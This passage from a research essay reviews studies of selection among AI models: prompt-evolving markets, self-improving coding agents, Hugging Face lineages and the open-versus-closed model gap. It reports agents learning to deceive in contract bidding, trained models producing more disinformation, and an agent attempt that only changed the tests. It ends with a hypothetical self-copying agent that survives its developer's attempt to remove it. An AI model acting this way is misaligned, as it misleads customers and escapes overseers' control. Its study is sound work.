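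Real data therefore help more when people concentrate them on a particular topic. In one simulation with ten topics, Gilestro used the same number of real examples either on a single topic or evenly across all ten. Concentrating the examples preserved about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7% when they were spread evenly.

Trained networks behaved roughly as the model predicts, though the differences depended on the type of network. One that generated 30 kinds of images produced only one kind after 15 generations of training on its own output. It kept all 30 when real images made up about 10% of the data. Two networks that generated artificial sequences collapsed more slowly than the model predicts because they assigned some probability to sequences absent from their training data, but this also meant they kept producing incorrect ones.

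The campaigns Anthropic describes are large enough to avoid some of this loss. In 16 million random answers, an ability that appears once in a million would turn up about 16 times. But distillers concentrate their questions on programming, reasoning and tool use, so a rare skill in another field may never appear, however many exchanges they collect.

Learning from several teachers helps only if the student keeps their strengths separate. Suppose one of four teachers shows a skill in 8% of its answers and the others never do. In an equal mixture of their answers, the skill appears in 2%. If the student then teaches the next generation alongside three others that lack the skill, its share falls to 0.5%. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised the same objection to Darwin in 1867, when people thought that offspring were an average of their parents. Genes are not diluted this way because offspring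 inherit them whole, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* found that combining models in a way that preserves each one's strongest contribution also prevents dilution.

Once every model in a lineage has lost an ability, training on the lineage's own output cannot restore it. Training on real data, or on the output of another lineage that still has the ability, can. A model that lost in the market could be the last one with some rare skill, and its outputs would then be worth collecting for training if someone had kept a working copy.

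## Selection experiments with language-model agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, made language-model agents compete for money and replaced the ones that went bankrupt. New agents inherited only from survivors, so the experiment shows what selection does when no agent absorbs the capabilities of those that failed.

### A market with bankruptcies

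Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents' only tool was for submitting the answer.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. The other market had no fines but charged the agent 1 unit for each token (a word or word fragment) it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it. To make the new agent, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

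Neither the agents nor Claude, which rewrote the prompts, knew the payment rules. The agents also never learned whether their answers were right, and they remembered nothing from earlier rounds. So the agents couldn't plan to win, and any adaptation had to come from some prompts replacing others.

At the start, the average agent lost money in both markets. In the market with fines, it answered 37% of problems correctly and lost 215 units per round (100 − 0.63 × 500), enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. In the market with a token charge, it wrote 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units. To break even, an agent had to answer 80% of problems correctly under the fines, or write no more than 100 tokens per answer under the token charge.

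Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

| | Fines for wrong answers | Charge for tokens | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
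| Share of final agents from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed under the token charge, even though the charge did not penalise wrong answers. Claude solves long arithmetic problems better when it writes out the steps, so prompts that saved tokens also produced more mistakes. Late prompts included "You are a silent calculator" in the market with the charge and "Double-check your calculations" in the market with fines. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

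Pilgrim and colleagues compare these cheap, useless agents with the selfish AI that Hendrycks predicts, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. The outcome depended on customers paying full price without checking the answers. If they had paid only for correct answers, an agent with 10% accuracy would have earned 10 units per round instead of 100.

### Why the neutral condition matters

Prompts might change in a consistent direction even without selection. A model that rewrites instructions may tend to make them longer and more careful, and after many rewrites this could look like adaptation. The neutral condition controlled for this by replacing two randomly chosen agents each round with new ones, whose prompts were rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents' prompts. Prompts still varied and passed to new agents, but success did not affect which ones spread.

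Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, this could be chance (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests), or rewriting alone may have produced about half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. The evidence for selection is stronger in the market with the token charge, because accuracy fell there instead of rising as it did in the neutral runs.

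Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition. Token use differed significantly under the charge but not under the fines, where it was 443 tokens compared with 383 in the neutral condition. Without the neutral runs, one could easily have attributed the increase under the fines to selection too.

### What the losers left behind

In eight of the ten runs with the token charge, all the final agents descended from just one of the 20 founders. Each new agent had only one parent, so even a successful agent could not add a useful instruction from another prompt to its own.

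A useful instruction could be lost because it was in the same prompt as a harmful one. Suppose a prompt tells an agent to check the last digit of its answer, which takes few tokens, and also to greet the customer at length. The long greetings bankrupt the agent, and both instructions are lost. Recombination could have separated them, as it separates good genes from bad ones.

Even so, accuracy reached 94% in the market with fines, so a population can improve a great deal without absorbing anything from its losers. But Claude could already multiply numbers step by step, and selection favoured prompts that made it do so rather than prompts that gave it a new ability. Under the token charge, selection favoured prompts that suppressed this ability, though Claude still had it. A developer who judged these agents by their answers could therefore blame the model for errors caused by the prompt.

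### Agents that learn from competition

In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, no agent improved during its lifetime, and only the mix of agents changed. Competition can also change a single agent that learns from its results. That agent survives a defeat and keeps the rest of its knowledge.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. In the simpler method, the researchers trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In an extended method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both versions, so it could learn from the losing version too.

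The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained selves. Real people also chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But harmful content became more common in nine of the ten cases El and Zou measured, which covered five kinds of content for each of the two models. Under the extended method, the share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was the share of Llama's posts with disinformation, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

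Some of the increases were small, and winning does not explain all of them. Under the simpler method, Qwen's rate of misrepresenting products rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, or about five more misleading pitches in a test on 1,024 products. Its pitches won only 50.1% of contests, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no advantage.

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), by Ying, Dai and colleagues, agents rewrote their own instructions. In each of 50 invented scenarios, two agents bid for a contract, each with private information about what it could really deliver. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor, who saw the private information and counted false claims. After bidding, an agent reviewed its own moves, its rival's moves and the results, then revised its instructions. A losing bidder could therefore copy a tactic from the winner.

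When the instructions did not mention deception, one revision raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. But even before any revision, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

Ying and colleagues also guided some agents towards honesty, and one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract. This is weak evidence that honesty helps agents win contracts, because the auditor still found more than five false claims per session. Agents revised without guidance made about 3.7 per session, though spread over more of their turns.

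Ying and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent can quickly learn to win by deceiving, which is worrying in itself, but it provides little evidence about which agents would take over a population. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and successful agents did not produce more copies than unsuccessful ones. The experiment therefore cannot establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once most of a population uses it.

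### Losers as copiers and as ancestors

Engineers have long used competition to improve AI systems, often by having the losers copy the winners. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many networks at once with different hyperparameters, the settings that control training. From time to time, they replaced a poorly performing network's weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one, changed the hyperparameters slightly and continued training. The copying went from winner to loser, as in Jung and colleagues' robots.

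A simplified version of one of Jaderberg and colleagues' examples shows what the loser gives up. Two networks each have two weights, x and y, which both start at 0.9. Their score is

1.2 − (x² + y²),

so the best possible score is 1.2, when both weights are 0. One network's settings let it improve only x, and the other's let it improve only y. Training separately, each brings one weight to 0 and gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39.

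Suppose the network that has solved y copies the one that has solved x. It then has x = 0 and y = 0.9, and with different settings it can bring y back to 0 and reach the best score. But the copying erased its earlier solution for y, so it has to learn y twice. Taking x from one network and y from the other would have given the best score at once.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the code around a fixed language model, such as the agent's tools and working methods. Every agent in its archive has some chance of becoming a parent, including weaker ones, but an agent is more likely to be chosen if it scores well and has few children. The system discards only agents that no longer run or can no longer edit code.

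Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. Progress was slower when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version.

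Like Digital Red Queen, the Darwin Gödel Machine can keep a weak agent because its descendants may be stronger, whereas M2N2 drops its weakest models. But each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has only one parent, so one branch cannot use another's inventions.

### Pooling across lineages

Several systems from 2026 remove that barrier. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) choose two parent agents at a time and show each one the other's past code changes and a record of a task it failed. Each parent then writes a modified version of itself. For comparison, they ran a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents saw only their own histories, until it had produced the same number of agents.

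Weng and colleagues traced the progress to nine improvements in the agents' tools. The best agent from the pooling system had eight of these, while the best agent from the separate lineages had five. The separate lineages had also discovered the other four, but on branches that did not lead to their best agent. Pooling also sped up repairs. When the researchers deliberately broke an agent's code, fixing it took an average of 1.4 rounds with a working partner and 5 rounds without one.

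In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare agents from different lineages that have tried the same task. If one succeeded and the other failed, the failing agent studies the successful attempt and edits its own code accordingly, without receiving any code from the other agent.

Population-Centered Evolution, which Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *The View from Nowhere*, comes closest to using losers' abilities. They noticed that in one run of the group-evolving system, the population together had solved 9 more of 60 tasks than its best agent. Agents that were worse overall had solved some of these extra tasks. Their own system compares every tested agent's attempts at a task, including attempts by agents too weak to become parents, and uses the comparison to improve a selected parent.

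One comparison covered 17 attempts to fix the same software fault. Six had solved it, ten had submitted nothing, and one had changed only the tests. The comparison suggested that allowing more retries did not reliably help. The selected parent could finish without checking whether it had produced a solution, so its child gained a check and a limited number of repair attempts. Failed attempts contributed to this improvement as evidence of what goes wrong, rather than as skills for the child to copy.

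*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that combines changes from several agents without making them compete. ELITE first makes several modified copies of one parent agent. A language model then reads the copies' code, works out which changes are compatible, and writes a single descendant that includes them. ELITE never tests how well the copies solve tasks.

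The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Scores from different rows are not comparable, because the experiments used different models and sets of tasks.

| Pooling system | Test | Pooling system's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 71.0 | 56.7, separate lineages |
| Weng and colleagues | Polyglot | 88.3 | 68.3, separate lineages |
| Liu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 78.3 | 73.3, separate lineages |
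| Liu and colleagues | Polyglot | 93.2 | 77.9, separate lineages |
| Yan and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 72.1 | 68.9, pooling between two parents |
| Yan and colleagues | Polyglot | 96.7 | 90.8, pooling between two parents |
| Ren and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | 85.6 | 86.7 and 88.3, two systems with separate lineages |

Pooling beat separate lineages in both experiments that set out to compare them, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Weng and colleagues also chose parents partly for being unusual, which may explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues' five-point lead on SWE-bench was a difference of three tasks out of 60. When they removed the comparisons between lineages from their system, its Polyglot score fell to 74.6%, below the separate lineages' 77.9%, even though it still had an extra way to learn from its own failures. This suggests that scores may vary by several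 points from run to run.

Yan and colleagues repeated their experiment, with two runs of each system on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot. On the tasks used during evolution, the best agent from every run of their system outperformed the best agent from any run of the group-evolving system. On Polyglot, the average gap between what the population could solve collectively and what its best agent could solve was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 14.4 for the group-evolving system. On SWE-bench the gap was 10.0 points, compared with 14.2, so other agents in the population could still solve many tasks that the best agent couldn't.

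To benefit from a rival's experience, an agent has to work out which differences between attempts mattered, not just have more records. Yan and colleagues tested one variant that supplied a separate summary of every agent's attempt but did not compare them. This and the other variants without a comparison across the population reached at most 93.3% on the Polyglot tasks used during evolution, while the variants with one reached at least 98.3%.

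ELITE performed almost as well as the separate lineages and ran 3.2 times faster than the better of the two. It still uses simple automatic checks to reject code that does not run properly, and performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed these checks. Combining improvements therefore required removing broken programs, but not making working ones compete.

### Rules set by the experimenters

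These experiments are all breeder scenarios, because people decided what counted as success and what followed from failure. Even agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how the system chooses parents. Pilgrim and colleagues describe their market as similar to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. Its rules guaranteed that rewritten copies of profitable prompts would replace bankrupt ones. The experiment could show which traits would spread under those rules, including traits nobody had put a price on, but not whether a real market would copy its winners as faithfully.

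The researchers also made absorption unusually easy. Agents in the pooling systems could read one another's code changes or detailed records of their work, which competing companies normally keep secret. The agents mostly shared the same underlying models, and their improvements were in readable text or code, which is much easier to reuse than a skill stored in weights.

Of the five conditions, these experiments provide the most evidence about gain. They show that agents with free access to one another's experience can often improve more than agents without it, at least at programming. But the researchers measured gain mainly by how many tasks the agents solved. Liu and colleagues did no dedicated safety audit of their evolved agents, and they warn that a harmful change an agent makes to itself can persist in its descendants.

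None of the experiments isolates the effect of drawing on defeated agents. A modified version of Pilgrim and colleagues' market could do so by giving each new agent instructions from two prompts. One prompt would always come from a profitable survivor, and the other would come from a bankrupt agent in some runs and from another survivor in the rest. If the populations that drew on bankrupt agents did better, the losers must have had something useful that the survivors lacked. If they did worse, copying rivals that were still in business would be the better strategy.

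## Observed descent and competition among released models

The best public record of descent among AI models is Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. It hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). A developer who uploads a modified model can name the model it came from, and researchers use this information to draw family trees.

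### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family tree starts with an IBM language model and has 147 members across five generations. Eighteen of them were derived directly from the IBM model, and only two of those 18 have descendants. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations long.

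Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the labels on each model's page, such as licence, languages and task, and giving rare labels more weight. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but two offspring of one parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because each offspring would differ from the parent independently.

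The pattern would make sense if developers tend to make the same changes. Suppose a base model lists 20 languages and has a restrictive licence. Two developers independently turn it into an English chatbot and publish the result under a permissive licence. The two chatbots then have the same language and licence labels as each other, but different ones from the base model.

Offspring had a different licence from their parent in 15% of 320,065 recorded cases and a different task in 23%. Most licence changes made the terms more permissive, though some may have broken the parent's licence. Offspring also listed fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and had about half as much documentation.

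Laufer and colleagues suggest that markets and developers' habits push models in these directions. They may be right, but the trends show how offspring differ from their parents, not which models have the most offspring, so the trends are not evidence of selection. If every developer loosened the licence and every model had the same number of offspring, permissive licences would spread without selection. The labels are also a poor guide to ability, since a chatbot that lists only English may still write good French.

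### Few models have two parents

Merging is the clearest way for separate lineages to combine, but it is uncommon on Hugging Face. Wei, Kang and colleagues built a network of 685,139 related models from records collected in February 2026 for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026). The network included 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models and 124,908 compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely. Only 14,455 models, about 2%, were merges.

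One of those merges combines the work of rival companies. The recorded parents of NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B include an image-reading model from Google and a language model from Alibaba. Because the two parents do different jobs, the merge is closer to connecting two components than to averaging two sets of weights. NVIDIA could use both models without either rival failing, because Google and Alibaba had published the weights.

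Text models rarely gain the ability to read images through fine-tuning or merging. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) reports that only 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models (0.2%) produced a model that handled both images and text. For merges, the figure was 12 of 11,594 (0.1%). When the parent could already handle images, 66% of its fine-tuned offspring were also labeled as able to. Cebrian concludes that the ability enters a family through a few founding models and then spreads among their descendants.

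These figures probably leave out a good deal of borrowing. About 60% of the models that handle images and text had no recorded parent, yet Cebrian notes that many such models contain an existing text model. Records for other models are also incomplete, since naming a parent is optional and nobody checks what is entered. *modelDNA* cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site list no parent.

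The weights can fill some of the gaps. *modelDNA* describes a method that samples weights from several models and works out which mixture of parents would produce a given merge. Suppose one parent has the weights 1, 4 and 2 at three positions, another has 3, 0 and 6, and the merged model has 1.5, 3 and 3. The merge must then be 75% of the first parent and 25% of the second. A test like this could reveal a rival's weights inside a competitor's model, but only if the investigator had both sets of weights.

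### Most lineages are short

For abilities to build up, developers must keep building on improved models. Wei and colleagues measured how often they do. For each model with a recorded parent and at least one descendant, they looked at new models from the next 90 days and calculated

index = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z),

where X is the number built on the model but not its parent, Z is the number built on the parent but not the model, and Y is the number built on both. If three developers build on the new model, two on its parent and one on both, the index is 1/6, or about 0.17.

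The average across 29,286 models was −0.53. A model would get that score if about 24% of later developers built on it and 76% built on its parent instead. The average is low partly because a popular base model may have hundreds of offspring, and none of them can easily have as many of its own. Still, an ability added to one of these offspring will usually not pass to later models. Only about 4% of the models in the network had both a parent and a descendant.

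People mostly use models that are close to a base model. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of Hugging Face downloads went to models that had been modified two or more times.

The family trees leave out inheritance between a company's successive models, which may be the most important kind. Wei and colleagues point out that Hugging Face does not record Alibaba's Qwen2 as an ancestor of Qwen3, although Qwen3 clearly continues the earlier model. A company can carry data, code and methods from one generation to the next even if it trains new weights from scratch. Abilities may therefore accumulate inside companies while most public lineages stay short.

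Factors other than quality could also help determine which models people reuse. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used 31 features of a model and its page, including its documentation and the software it works with, to predict popularity. Given one popular and one less popular model, the best predictor would rank them correctly about 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes. This doesn't show that good documentation causes downloads, since large developers may both write better documentation and make better models.

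### What happens to losing models

A published model can fall far behind its rivals and still have descendants. Wei and colleagues list Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) among the widely reused models in the network's largest family cluster. Newer models far outperform both, but anyone with a copy of either can keep building on it, whatever happens to the company that made it.

When a developer retires a closed model, whose weights it keeps private, it normally stops running the model for customers but may keep the weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This preserves the models' abilities but gives rivals no access to them. The developer is in the best position to carry anything useful into its next model, so a defeated model's abilities usually stay with its developer.

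A rival could gain access by buying the developer. In August 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) describes the deal as part of Musk's effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

SpaceX bought the whole company, so it got several things at once:

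- Customers: WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports that access to Cursor's many expert programmers was probably part of the attraction.
- Staff: according to a short blog post by ypyl (2026), *Spacex Acquires Cursor Maker Anysphere in $60B Deal*, Cursor's engineers helped fill a gap left by dozens of specialists who had quit xAI.
- Data: The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor in $60 billion all-stock deal* counts Cursor's private data among its main assets.
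- Model development: Cursor was promising a bigger push into models when SpaceX announced the deal, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B*.

The buyer could use the data to make its models more capable, since records of which suggestions programmers accept, reject or rewrite are useful for training a coding model. Autobound (2026), a site that summarises business news, repeats a claim that one model's documentation disclosed training on anonymised records of work in Cursor. If this secondhand claim is right, those records mainly showed human programmers at work, along with whatever Cursor's AI had contributed.

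Cursor was ahead of xAI in this market when xAI bought it using SpaceX shares, so it was not a defeated rival. eWeek reports that Cursor's annual revenue had grown tenfold in under a year to more than $1 billion, while xAI had few business customers and had been through job cuts.

The two companies had also begun to share abilities before the purchase. The Free Press Journal reports that xAI had been training its coding agent, Grok Build, jointly with Cursor for several months. According to WTOP, SpaceX could instead have paid $10 billion to "work together" with Cursor. People ran this absorption, since managers and shareholders decided what would combine and at what price.

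SpaceX also rents computing power to competitors. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that Google is among the customers and that the income helps pay for SpaceX's own models. Competition between AI developers does not always mean that one side takes the other's resources.

### How closely rivals follow one another

If developers were constantly absorbing one another's abilities, followers should stay close to leaders. Several groups have measured the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

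The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry reported that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older groups of models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

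The table adds results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| What the test measured | Source of the estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
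| Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, models including GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Assembling IKEA furniture from photos, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

The gap depends on the day it is measured as well as the test. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the gap by Raschka's measure was 64 days. It then grew by one day every day because no open-weight model beat Kimi's score. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

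All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, and Kimi's 93-day gap doesn't show how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

### Why a short gap is weak evidence of copying

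A developer can stay close behind the leader without taking anything from it. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold each year. If the follower always has half as much as the leader, it will stay about 3.6 months behind (log₁₀ 2 = 0.30 years). A steady gap of three or four months is therefore consistent with both developers improving independently at the same rate.

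With a tenth as much computing power, the same follower would be a year behind. This is closer to the position of some Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A follower with so much less computing power needs some other advantage to stay within a few months of the leader, but copying a model's abilities is only one possibility.

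A trailing developer could also find more efficient methods or reproduce the leader's ideas. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although they had limited information about it. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months. They learned from o1 that the approach worked, but they still had to train the ability into their own models. Competing programs in Core War came to behave more alike without even learning that much from each other, because they faced similar opponents.

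Epoch AI doubts that new methods or borrowed ideas favour followers much, because leaders also have talented researchers and can borrow ideas in return. It thinks training on a leader's outputs does favour followers, and guesses that this could offset part, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage. The guess is rough because it is based mainly on the benchmark scores of a few distilled models.

Individual models raise the same difficulty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, argues that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but explains far less than all of its performance. K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, and a preliminary estimate put its general ability exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. A jump above the trend would have been stronger evidence of copying, although a trend can itself include years of copying.

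Developers can often take capabilities more easily from a trailing model than from a leading one. The leading models are closed, but many trailing models have public weights, which a leading company can inspect, run and modify. If a small developer's open-weight model proved unusually good at Malay, for instance, a leading company could learn from it without waiting for the developer to fail. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because they cannot examine the leading company's weights.

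### Who selects models today

Developers decide which models to train, release and retire, and whether others may build on them, and they can change these decisions quickly. Epoch AI reports that Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later leaned towards closed ones, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. When a developer stops publishing weights, outsiders can no longer extend that lineage, however good its latest model is.

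Customers influence these decisions, but the models they use most can differ from those that earn the most. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, had open weights in August 2026. Between May and September 2025, however, providers of closed models received 96% of the revenue there. The figures come from different years, but they suggest that a model can be heavily used without earning much money for a successor, so heavy use is not equivalent to biological fitness.

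Benchmarks affect which models customers try and which versions developers keep. They can also favor models that do better on tests than in practical work, and Mowshowitz suspects that K3 is one of them. Governments affect selection less directly. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and therefore how many models they can train and how large those models can be.

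People still make the choices, but no single person or organisation controls the outcome, so much of this selection may be what Darwin called unconscious selection. More automation would not by itself show that selection no longer depended on people, because people can still choose the tests, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Stronger evidence would come from a lineage that kept growing after people had stopped supporting it. Suppose an agent earns money online, rents its own servers and makes modified copies of itself. Its developer then withdraws it, and the hosting companies try to remove it. If some variants survive because they are better at earning money or finding new servers, and their descendants become more common, then selection depends on how well the variants do in their environment. Investigators would need records of who paid for the servers and who started each copy,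 because a criminal group secretly running the agents could produce the same pattern.
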